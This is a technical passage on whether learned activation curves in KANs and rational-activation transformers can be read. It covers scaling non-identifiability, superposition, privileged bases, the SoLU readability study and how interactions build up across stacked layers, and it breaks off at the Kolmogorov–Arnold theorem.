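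Because all the hidden units in a layer share one activation function, the function's shape can show how the whole layer behaves. If the curve is nearly straight over the range of its inputs, the FFN does little more than multiply by a single matrix. If the curve has a bump, some hidden units may respond more strongly to moderate inputs than to large ones.

As with splines, such conclusions hold only over the range that the inputs reach. Tang and Townsend showed that range by plotting each curve over a histogram of its inputs for VGG8, a small image classifier that is not a transformer. In most layers, the curve started close to GELU and soon developed a small dip near zero and a bump to the right of it. Most inputs fell in this region, so the network was using the dip and the bump.

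### The same network with a different curve

Even with a histogram, two networks that behave identically can have different curves. Suppose that network A passes its input $x$ straight to the activation function

$$F_A(z) = \frac{z^2}{1 + z^2},$$

where $z$ is the value on the curve's horizontal axis, so here $z = x$. The plot is a valley with its lowest point at 0, and it reaches a height of one half at −1 and 1.

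Network B first stretches and shifts the input to $z = 3x + 6$. It can still produce the same output if its activation function undoes that step. Since $x = (z-6)/3$, we put this expression into $F_A$ and multiply out:

$$F_B(z) = \frac{\left(\frac{z-6}{3}\right)^2}{1 + \left(\frac{z-6}{3}\right)^2} = \frac{4 - \frac{4}{3}z + \frac{1}{9}z^2}{1 + \left|4 - \frac{4}{3}z + \frac{1}{9}z^2\right|}.$$

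This is again a rational function of degree two, in the safe form with an absolute value. Its valley is three times as wide and has its lowest point at 6. For $x = 1$, network A has $z = 1$ and network B has $z = 9$, and both output one half. Their outputs also match for every other input. Someone who saw only the plots would conclude that one network gives its weakest response to a value of 0 and the other to a value of 6.

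The same thing works for any rational function. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor $s$ divides each coefficient $a_j$ by $s^j$ and each $b_k$ by $s^k$. A shift mixes the coefficients but doesn't raise the degree of either polynomial. Tang and Townsend conclude that for any scale $s \neq 0$ and shift $t$, new coefficients $\theta'$ exist such that

$$F_\theta(sx + t) = F_{\theta'}(x).$$

Their formula has a constant term inside the absolute value, like the 4 in the example. KAT's formula lacks this term, so KAT can usually only approximate a shift, though it can absorb any stretch exactly.

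In a transformer, the stretch and shift can come from LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a token's vector $u$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each channel:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

In KAT, the first set of functions in each block receives these values directly. Doubling every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in that step and adjusting the coefficients to match would change the plots but not the model's output. The doubling would have to cover the whole layer, because its groups share some of their coefficients. RAFT's functions and KAT's second set come after a weight matrix, and that matrix and its biases can stretch and shift the inputs in the same way.

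The scale of the function's output is also arbitrary, since doubling the curve's height and halving the next weight matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. The input and output scaling factors can each be negative, so a curve and its mirror image, or a bump and a dip, can belong to equivalent networks.

An ordinary MLP with GELU doesn't have this problem. GELU has no coefficients to adjust, so doubling the weights in front of it changes what the network computes. With a trainable curve, the coefficients can be adjusted to cancel the doubling.

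Tang and Townsend call this non-identifiability, meaning that different parameter values give exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A penalty on large weights would favour one scale over another, but because of the size of the weights rather than anything in the data.

*Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same difficulty in networks with two or three layers. Before testing whether a method can recover the known coefficients of activation functions, it fixes one coefficient to 1 in every hidden layer except the last, because otherwise the solution would not be unique.

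### Which features of a curve survive

Some features stay the same however someone stretches, shifts or flips the curve.

| Feature of the curve | Unchanged by stretching, shifting and flipping? |
|---|---|
| Total number of bumps and dips | yes |
| Whether it always moves in one direction | yes |
| Relative distances between its turning points | yes |
| Which of the network's inputs land on which part of the curve | yes |
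| Slope, width and height | no |
| Position of a bump along the horizontal axis | no, if the formula can absorb a shift |
| Whether a feature is a bump or a dip, or lies to the left or right | no |

If one layer's curve in RAFT's plots has two turning points and another's has none, the difference is real. But a difference in slope between two layers may only reflect the size of their weights.

Differences between tasks are easier to interpret because every fine-tuned model started from the same pretrained weights. Fang and colleagues also tried learning rates for the curves that were 2 to 250 times those for the other parameters. The weights probably didn't change enough to cancel a large change in the curve, so the flat top-layer curves on MNLI and QQP probably mean that the FFN contributes less. Measuring the size of the FFN's output would confirm this.

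The claim that no curve resembles GELU needs a similar check. Fitting the four constants in $c\,f(ax + b) + d$, as in the toy problem, would show whether any of RAFT's curves is a stretched or flipped GELU.

A researcher could remove most of the ambiguity by measuring the horizontal axis from the average input, in standard deviations of the inputs, and the height in standard deviations of the outputs. Networks A and B would then have identical plots. The only remaining ambiguity would be between mirror images.

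### Learned activations with billions of parameters

The largest models with learned activation functions use much simpler curves. Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, introduced xIELU, which joins a parabola on the right to an exponential curve on the left:

$$\mathrm{xIELU}(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha_p x^2 + 0.5x & x > 0 \\ \alpha_n(e^x - 1 - x) + 0.5x & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

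Each layer learns its own $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_n$. The language model with 1.1 billion parameters has 24 layers, so 48 numbers shape all its activation functions, and the one with 3 billion parameters has 36 layers and 72 such numbers. The larger model reached a perplexity of 9.56, compared with 9.71 for a SwiGLU model with equal parameters and compute, and the two had almost the same average score on standard benchmarks.

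The formula determines most of the curve before training begins. The method keeps $\alpha_p$ positive, so the right side always bends upward, and it keeps $\alpha_n$ above 0.5, so the left side always has a dip. When both numbers are at their starting value of 0.8, the lowest point is about −0.21, at $x \approx -0.98$. Training can change how strongly each side bends but can't add a second dip. The shapes are therefore easy to describe, but each gives us only two trained numbers to learn from.

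Huang and Schlag plotted the learned values in both models and found that $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_n$ fell with depth. They interpret this as the network reducing its nonlinearity where it handles higher-level representations. That is an informative claim about models at least ten times larger than RAFT or KAT, but it has the same scaling problem. For positive inputs, halving $\alpha_p$ has no effect if the weights before the function double and those after it halve:

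$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}(2x)^2 + 0.5\,(2x)\right] = \alpha_p x^2 + 0.5x.$$

A lower $\alpha_p$ in deeper layers could therefore mean that those layers receive larger inputs, not that they are more nearly linear. For negative inputs, the exponential prevents $\alpha_n$ from trading off exactly against the weights, but near zero $e^x - 1 - x$ is close to $x^2/2$, so the trade-off is almost the same. To tell whether deeper layers are more linear, we would need to multiply each layer's $\alpha$ values by the typical size of its inputs.

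They also tested xIPReLU, a version that takes less compute and has a parabola on both sides. The exchange is exact everywhere for this function, so it leaves only the ratio of $\alpha_n$ to $\alpha_p$ unchanged. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, $\alpha_n$ again fell with depth, but they call the behavior of $\alpha_p$ counterintuitive. Rescaling changes both numbers by the same factor, so it can't explain why they followed different patterns, but it does mean that neither pattern has a clear meaning by itself.

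Huang and Schlag made the constant 0.5 trainable in a 1.1-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement. They think this is probably because the weights after the function can already control the same thing.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that use xIELU and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. xIELU has two learned numbers per layer. The larger model has 80 layers of 43,008 hidden units each, so 160 learned numbers shape the activation functions of about 3.4 million units. The smaller model has 32 layers and 64 such numbers.

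Hernández-Cano and colleagues present xIELU as a way to make training more efficient and stable, and none of their report's section headings refers to the learned values. But they released the weights along with intermediate versions, so anyone could extract the 160 values and track them through training. The curves are somewhat easier to compare because Apertus has no bias terms to shift the input before it reaches the function. Zero on the horizontal axis therefore always means the same thing, and only the scale is ambiguous.

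*Polynomial Composition Activations* (2024) tests another family of activations, which combine powers of the input, in language models with about a billion parameters. It analyzes their effects on the rest of the network. With PolyNorm, one member of the family, the weight matrices had higher rank (less redundancy) than with SwiGLU, GELU or ReLU, and the layers were less similar to one another than with SwiGLU. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its rank, so the rank comparison avoids the scaling problem, but it doesn't show what the learned curves look like.

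### Training the curves while the weights stay frozen

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by keeping the weights fixed, as Yin, Yang and Wang (2025) did in *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity*. Their method, NoRA, adapts a trained transformer by replacing its fixed activation functions with rational functions, one for each group of channels, and then training small changes to their coefficients.

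The adapted model was a vision transformer with 5.5 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it reached 77.5% accuracy, slightly above the 77.2% from fine-tuning everything. A new classification layer was also trained, and the main comparison doesn't include a model in which only that layer changed, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the curves.

In another test, Yin and colleagues trained only the constant terms $a_0$ and $b_0$ and reached 74.9%. They describe this as changing the offset and scale while leaving the shape fixed. That isn't quite right for a rational function. Raising $a_0$ by an amount $\delta$ adds

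$$\frac{\delta}{1 + |b_0 + b_1x + \dots + b_nx^n|}$$

to the curve, which is largest where the denominator is smallest. It therefore adds a hump rather than raising the whole curve evenly.

Because the weights before and after each function stay frozen, they can't cancel a stretch or shift in the curve. If a slope doubles during this kind of training, the layer responds differently. Plots from before and after NoRA would therefore be easier to interpret than RAFT's, but the main text of the NoRA paper reports only accuracy and computing requirements, not the adapted curves.

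Yin and colleagues also adapted Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five sets of instructions. They combined NoRA with LoRA, a method that makes small changes to the weight matrices. The combination raised the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.3 to 0.8 points over LoRA alone. Because LoRA also changes the weights, anyone comparing the curves would again have to check whether the weights had compensated for part of the change.

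## Does a readable curve tell us what its input means?

We can read a curve without knowing what its input means. In the toy KAN, Alice knew that two of her horizontal axes were $x$ and $y$. In a transformer, an edge function takes one coordinate of the residual stream as input, and that coordinate may combine parts of many unrelated features. Learned functions create an incentive for features to line up with single coordinates during training, but nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in a KAN or rational-activation transformer. The closest large experiment, from 2022, made many more neurons readable in most of its models but had much less effect at 50 billion parameters.

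### More features than coordinates

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether the current word is inside a quotation. Language models probably represent far more features than their vectors have coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own coordinate, and these directions are not all perpendicular.

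Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing three colors in two coordinates. Red points along $(1, 0)$, green along $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue along $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A mixture of $r$ red, $g$ green and $b$ blue then becomes

$$(x_1, x_2) = \left(r - \tfrac12 g - \tfrac12 b,\;\; \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(g - b)\right).$$

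A value of −0.5 in the first coordinate could mean pure green or pure blue, and only the second coordinate distinguishes them. Some colors even become identical, as when dark red $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and salmon $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ both end up at $(\tfrac13, 0)$. This can't happen if at most two of red, green and blue are ever present together, so superposition works best when few features are active at a time. In their idealized model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that $d$ coordinates can store $n$ well-spread features and usually reveal which are active, as long as the number active at once is at most of order $d/\log n$.

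A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron (one hidden unit of an MLP) that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found the problem especially severe in transformer language models. Superposition would explain it, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, if a curve's input is a polysemantic unit, its horizontal axis mixes several meanings.

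### A squared curve on a mixed input

Suppose that a coordinate carries $u + v$, where $u$ measures how much the text is about food and $v$ measures whether the current word is a verb. An edge function that squares its input has a perfectly readable shape, but its output is

$$(u + v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2.$$

The plot is the same parabola whatever the values of $u$ and $v$. With only one feature active, at strength 1, the output is 1. With both active at strength 1, the output is 4, not the 2 we would get by adding their separate outputs. The extra 2 comes from the middle term, which is an interaction between the food and verb features. If $u$ is 1 and $v$ is −1, the output is 0, as if both features were absent.

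The interaction comes from the curvature. A straight line with slope $a$ maps $u + v$ to $au + av$, which keeps the two contributions separate. Most edges in the 10-million-parameter fish model bend only gently, so each one should mix features less than a parabola would.

Interactions are also rare if the features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 1% of tokens, both are active on one token in 10,000. On the other tokens, the edge computes $u^2$, $v^2$ or zero. But someone who sees an output of 1 still can't tell whether food or a verb caused it.

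The fish model's FFNs can't multiply two coordinates, but they can multiply two features that share coordinates. If one coordinate carries $u + v$ and another carries $u - v$, two parabolas of opposite sign give

$$(u + v)^2 - (u - v)^2 = 4uv.$$

Training may therefore favor mixed coordinates when the model needs a product of two features. This follows from the algebra, but it would take an experiment to find out whether trained models use such coordinates.

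A real coordinate may mix far more than two features. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note that a feature pointing in a random direction contributes about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of $d$ coordinates. That is about 5% in the fish model, which has 384 coordinates. Each edge function would then receive a small contribution from every active feature.

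### Why coordinates can be arbitrary

The attention layers and FFNs of an ordinary transformer use matrices to read from the residual stream and write to it. This means we can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does. If $R$ is a rotation, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$, which undoes the rotation:

$$(W R^\top)(R\mathbf{x}) = W\mathbf{x}.$$

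*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, works through this argument for transformers with RMSNorm, a common version of the rescaling step that commutes with rotations.

Suppose the first coordinate carries $u$ and the second carries $v$. After a 45-degree rotation, they carry $(u - v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u + v)/\sqrt2$. The original and rotated networks give the same output for every text, although each coordinate has one meaning in the original network and two in the rotated one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can correspond exactly at every layer even though no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other.

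*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that something similar happens in practice. Its hypothesis is that transformers of the same design, trained from different random seeds, compute the same function except that the residual stream is rotated. The largest model tested was Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters. If the hypothesis holds, a label for coordinate 17 in one training run is little help in interpreting coordinate 17 in another.

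Edge functions remove most of this freedom. Suppose that a single-layer KAN block computes $x_1^2$. Written in the coordinates $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ of the rotated network, the same quantity is

$$x_1^2 = \tfrac12 x_1'^2 + x_1'x_2' + \tfrac12 x_2'^2.$$

The middle term multiplies two coordinates, which a single KAN layer can't do, so the rotated network no longer fits the design. Reordering units still leaves the result unchanged, as *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) shows for the hidden nodes of KANs, but it doesn't mix their meanings. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), GELU, SiLU and ReLU also allow only reordering, plus rescaling in the case of ReLU.

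Researchers call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A spline KAN applied directly to the residual stream gives the stream a privileged basis. KAT's first set of functions can too, but they start as the identity, so they have no such effect until training makes them nonlinear. In RAFT, a weight matrix comes between the residual stream and the learned function, so only the hidden units have a privileged basis, as in an ordinary MLP.

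### Would training line features up with coordinates?

There is some reason to expect a curve's input to represent a single feature. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) cites experiments in which applying activation functions to each coordinate separately made representations tend to align with the coordinate axes. If a KAN has to compute the square of one feature, the easiest arrangement is to give that feature its own coordinate.

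The hidden units of ordinary MLPs have a privileged basis, yet many of them are polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function encourages features to align with neurons, but that the benefit of storing more features can outweigh this. The pressure to align may also be weak in a KAN transformer, because attention still reads the residual stream through matrices, which work equally well with any rotation of the stream. Edge functions that are nearly straight lines also work about equally well with any rotation.

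No published study seems to have checked this alignment in a KAN or rational-activation transformer. The audits by Alves and Vicente and by Adler and colleagues had other aims.

An easy first test would be to compare the kurtosis of token vectors in a KAN transformer and an MLP transformer trained on the same text. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah calculate it by treating the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample of numbers. If the features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3, and a higher value means that some coordinates stand out. The MLP model is essential as a control because ordinary transformers also score above 3.

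### Coordinates that stand out in ordinary transformers

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes reached values above 6 or below -6, which they counted as outliers. After a random rotation, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, so the original coordinates were special in some way.

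To find the cause, they first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. Next, they put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. The models performed as well as before, which shows that transformers don't need special coordinates to work. The researchers provisionally blamed Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the reasoning. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

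So a coordinate can stand out because of how the training algorithm works, without carrying a single concept. But some outliers have a role that people can name. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced outliers in the last layer of many modern models to a tendency to predict common words. When a common word would be wrong, the other coordinates counteract the outliers. This is encouraging for labeling axes, but it covers only a few coordinates, in a layer with no later FFN to read them.

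The best evidence that residual coordinates can have clear meanings comes from models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Sparsity also prevents free rotation of the coordinates, since rotating a sparse matrix normally fills in its zeros. Each neuron can read or write only a few coordinates, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many of them.

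In one of these models, three residual coordinates detect an opening bracket, and coordinate 1249 measures how deeply the current list is nested. If an edge function took coordinate 1249 as its input, we would know what that input represents, but its scale would still depend on context. The model calculates depth by averaging over the preceding tokens, so the same depth gives a smaller value in a longer text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly.

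The researchers examined three tasks by hand, which they chose because the tasks seemed simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. When they checked the units on the full range of training text, some but not all had a single meaning. They report that keeping these sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult. The models use fixed GELU activations, so the readable coordinates come from the sparse weights and not from learned curves.

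### SoLU: changing the activation to make neurons readable

The largest test of whether a different activation function makes neurons easier to understand is the 2022 study of softmax linear units (SoLU) by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. SoLU is a fixed activation function. For hidden unit $i$, it computes

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The fraction gives most of the weight to the largest inputs, so strongly active neurons suppress the others. An input of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ stays almost unchanged, but $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ shrinks to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it uses one neuron but loses most of it if spread over many.

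By itself, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret but harmed performance about as much as shrinking the model by 30–50%. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones, with differences equivalent to making the model at most 5% larger or smaller.

To measure readability, the researchers tested models at five sizes, drawing 60 neurons at random from each SoLU model and 60 from its matching baseline. They drew another 60 from a model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660. Some of the researchers evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 passages of text in which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses.

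| Model | Neurons judged interpretable, ordinary activation | Neurons judged interpretable, SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Four sizes from 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers, 50 billion parameters | 33% | 42% |

At 50 billion parameters, SoLU's advantage amounts to about 25 neurons out of 60 instead of 20, which could easily be chance. The researchers didn't know why it shrank, though they suggested that neurons in larger models might represent concepts too sophisticated for people to recognize in two minutes. But the ordinary models stay near one third at every size.

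The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement. The scores also depended on how strict the evaluators were. One of them judged only about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two.

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have hidden some features. It enlarges small vectors, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk across many neurons can return to full strength. Evaluators looked at the neurons before this step and would have missed such a feature. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak responses were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind, so this evidence is informal, but it suggests that SoLU made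 some features clearer and others harder to find.

The authors later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. It uses only the strongest responses, so it can't show whether a neuron has one meaning when it responds weakly. A learned curve has the same problem if its reader labels the far end of the axis and assumes the label holds for the rest.

SoLU is closer to the one-number functions in KANs and rational transformers than its formula suggests. The sum in the denominator is the same for every neuron, and the following LayerNorm cancels it:

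$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})) = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}\,e^{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The model therefore behaves exactly as if each neuron used the curve $xe^x$, which a spline or rational function could approximate over a limited range. The neurons in that equivalent model would have different values from those the evaluators saw, although the model's outputs would be the same.

### Explaining single units in 2025 and 2026

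More recent studies use language models to write and check explanations, but they don't provide another series of results across model sizes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by studying Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The key-value memories are the FFN's own hidden units, each considered together with the direction it writes to the residual stream. The result is encouraging for reading units directly, but sparse autoencoders are an imperfect standard of comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many of the features they find may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behavior.

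*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a stricter test on single weights in MLP layers. The test set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark", each written as a short program.

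For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of the text didn't count. For the strictest score, the rule also had to work reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Weights explained, same text | Weights explained, new text | Weights explained reliably |
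|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures for the sparse models count only nonzero weights. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation, but only 0.4% still did under the strictest test. This doesn't necessarily mean that the other weights have many meanings, because none of the sampled weights had a large effect on its own, and small effects are hard to measure reliably.

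The same method would suit KANs, where each edge has a function instead of a weight. Researchers could switch off one edge at a time to find the contexts where it matters, then record its input in those contexts to see which part of the curve the model uses. If a single rule explained the edge across new text, a reader could begin to label the input axis. But the curve would be polysemantic, even with a simple shape, if the edge needed one rule for food and another for verbs.

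## What happens to readability when functions are summed and stacked?

When curves are summed, each plot still shows exactly what its curve adds, but each curve has less influence on the total. Stacking layers reduces readability more, because an early curve's effect on the output then depends on inputs that its plot doesn't show. Experiments with KANs of up to about a thousand curves mostly support this, although some deeper networks stay readable because their curves are nearly straight. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a transformer, so the argument for models of 10 million parameters or more relies on arithmetic and theory.

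### One output, 384 curves

Each FFN output in the 10-million-parameter fish model is an exact sum of 384 edge functions. So if the fifth coordinate moves from 0.2 to 0.8, the output changes by $\phi_{j,5}(0.8) - \phi_{j,5}(0.2)$, whatever the other 383 coordinates are.

A physics experiment shows how readable a sum can be. In *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?*, Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2024) trained KANs to distinguish two kinds of simulated particle collision from 22 measurements. Their smallest network has a single layer of 22 curves, one for each measurement. It adds the curves' outputs, and a fixed S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability. If the measurements were independent, each curve in the ideal network would be a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a value is in one kind of collision than in the other.

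The researchers calculated those ratios from the data, and the learned curves resembled them. Some curves differed, for example in overall size, which they attribute to correlations between the measurements. Ranking the measurements by the average size of their curves also gave much the same order as two standard methods. So these curves had readable shapes, inputs and roles, and the network still classified 81.5% of collisions correctly, about 1.5 percentage points lower than deeper KANs.

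### Changes that cancel

Even in a single sum, the data don't fully determine the curves. We can raise one curve by 0.5 everywhere and lower another by 0.5, and the output stays the same. Splines can shift this way because their bumps add up to 1 at every point on the grid, so adding 0.5 to all the bump coefficients raises the whole curve by 0.5. Each output in the fish model has 383 free constants of this kind.

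The height and sign of a single curve therefore mean little. The activity score in Alves and Vicente's audit measures height, so it has the same problem. A reader can fix this by subtracting each curve's average over real text and combining the averages into one constant per output.

The rescaling step before the block creates a less obvious freedom. LayerNorm, before it applies its learned scale and shift, gives each token's vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). For 384 rescaled coordinates $u_i$, this means

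$$\sum_i u_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i u_i^2 = 384.$$

Adding $0.1u_i^2 - 0.1$ to every curve leading to one output gives each plot a parabola, but the additions sum to $0.1 \times 384 - 0.1 \times 384 = 0$ for every possible token. We can add straight lines with equal slopes in the same way. RMSNorm fixes only the sum of squares, so the parabolas still cancel under it but the lines don't.

Nothing in particular would lead training to add such a parabola to every curve, but no amount of text could rule it out. Someone who finds the same gentle bend in hundreds of curves should check whether the bends cancel. One way is to add the shared line and parabola that make the 384 curves as straight as possible, then read the adjusted curves.

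### How much does one curve matter?

If the 384 contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, each accounts for 1/384 of the output's variance, or about 0.26%. Removing one changes the output by about 5% of its usual spread, since the spread of the sum grows with the square root of the number of curves. Each curve would account for half the variance in the first layer of the toy problem, which sums two curves, and 0.03% in the second layer of a full-sized KAN at GPT-2's dimensions, which has 3,072 inputs.

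One curve would then explain almost nothing about the output, however clear its shape. But the contributions may be very unequal. If ten of the 384 curves had ten times the standard deviation of the rest, those ten would account for 73% of the variance, and a reader could start with them.

Small KANs can be this uneven, especially when training encourages it. In the toy problem, the penalty and pruning left three of fifteen curves. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes another way to encourage sparsity, with trainable gates that select among candidate functions during training. One could test whether a few curves dominate each output of the fish model by recording every curve's contribution on real text and calculating how many it takes to reach, say, 90% of the variance.

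### How a second layer creates interactions

Take a KAN with two inputs, one hidden node and one output:

$$f(x, y) = g\big(a(x) + b(y)\big).$$

The hidden node is a plain sum, so $x$ and $y$ contribute to it separately. Let $a(x) = x^2$, $b(y) = y$ and $g(h) = h^2$. The output is then

$$(x^2 + y)^2 = x^4 + 2x^2y + y^2.$$

Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 always raises the hidden node by 1, but the effect on the output depends on $y$. The output rises by 1 if $y$ is 0, rises by 7 if $y$ is 3, and falls by 1 if $y$ is −1. The plot of $a$ is the same parabola in all three cases, so we can't tell from the plot alone whether increasing $x$ raises or lowers the output.

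For smooth curves, calculus gives the strength of the interaction:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y} = g''(h)\,a'(x)\,b'(y).$$

As with mixed coordinates, the interaction needs a bend in the later curve. It also needs a slope in both earlier ones.

This gives some hope for the fish model, whose curves mostly bend gently. The residual stream also carries each block's output forward unchanged, so part of an early curve's contribution reaches the end without passing through later curves. The rest can pass through up to five more KAN layers, with attention and rescaling in between, and each of these can add interactions. Nobody has measured how much of the finished model's behavior is still approximately additive.

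### Degrees and coefficients

Polynomials show how complexity can grow with depth. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that stacking $L$ layers of polynomials of degree $P$ can produce a polynomial of degree $P^L$, so two layers of parabolas can give degree four.

The coefficients also become entangled. A simplified version of their example puts the parabola $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$ into a second parabola $b_0 + b_1h + b_2h^2$. The three highest coefficients of the result are

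| Power of $x$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| $x^4$ | $b_2a_2^2$ |
| $x^3$ | $2b_2a_1a_2$ |
| $x^2$ | $b_1a_2 + b_2(a_1^2 + 2a_0a_2)$ |

The bend of the first curve, $a_2$, affects all three coefficients, so adjusting it to remove the $x^4$ term would also change the other two. Every coefficient of the combined function depends on more than one layer.

For rational functions, the degree is the larger of the degrees of the numerator and denominator, and it multiplies in the same way. A chain of twelve functions of degree five, one for each layer of RAFT or the small GPT-2, can therefore have degree

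$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625.$$

Tang and Townsend regard this as a strength of rational networks, because a few low-degree functions can represent one of extremely high degree. The twelve functions in the chain have about 120 coefficients in total, while an arbitrary rational function of the same degree would have nearly 500 million. With the safe version, the result is only piecewise rational because of the absolute value. A whole layer can have a higher degree than a single chain, because adding fractions with different denominators also raises the degree.

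The degree sets an upper limit on how often a curve can turn, and some functions reach it. The Chebyshev polynomial

$$T_5(x) = 16x^5 - 20x^3 + 5x$$

has four turning points between −1 and 1, and a person could easily describe it. Feeding it into itself gives a curve with 24 turning points. A chain of twelve copies has 244,140,624 turning points, although all twelve plots are identical and easy to read.

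But composing twelve copies of $x^5$ gives $x^{244{,}140{,}625}$, which has the same degree and a one-term formula. Composing twelve nearly straight curves could also give a degree of 244 million and a plot that still looks nearly straight. So the degree shows how complicated a deep network could become, but it doesn't measure the complexity of a trained one.

### Paths through the network

Another way to measure depth is to count routes. Picture the six KAN layers of the fish model stacked directly on top of one another, without attention. A path starts at one of 384 coordinates and then goes to one of 384 coordinates in each layer, so there are

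$$384^7 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

paths, made from only 884,736 curves. The residual connections, which let a value skip a block, would add less than 2%. Attention would add many more by connecting different tokens.

In a network without any nonlinear functions, we could split the output into one contribution for each path. Curves prevent this, since what a later curve does with one contribution depends on everything else that arrives with it. The paths still have an exact meaning for very small changes. By the chain rule, the effect of a small nudge to one input is a sum over all the paths to the output, and each path contributes the product of the slopes along it:

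$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths from } i}\phi_1'\,\phi_2'\cdots\phi_6'.$$

A reader could find each curve's slope on its plot, at the input value the current text produces. Different text would change the input values and therefore the slopes.

A computer can multiply six 384-by-384 tables of slopes instead of listing the paths, which gives the same answer and takes little computation. Describing the result to a person is hard, though, unless most of the paths contribute so little that we can ignore them.

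### What the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees

It might seem that mathematics rules out the need for so much depth. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which Kolmogorov proved in 1957, says that any continuous function of $n$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, has the form

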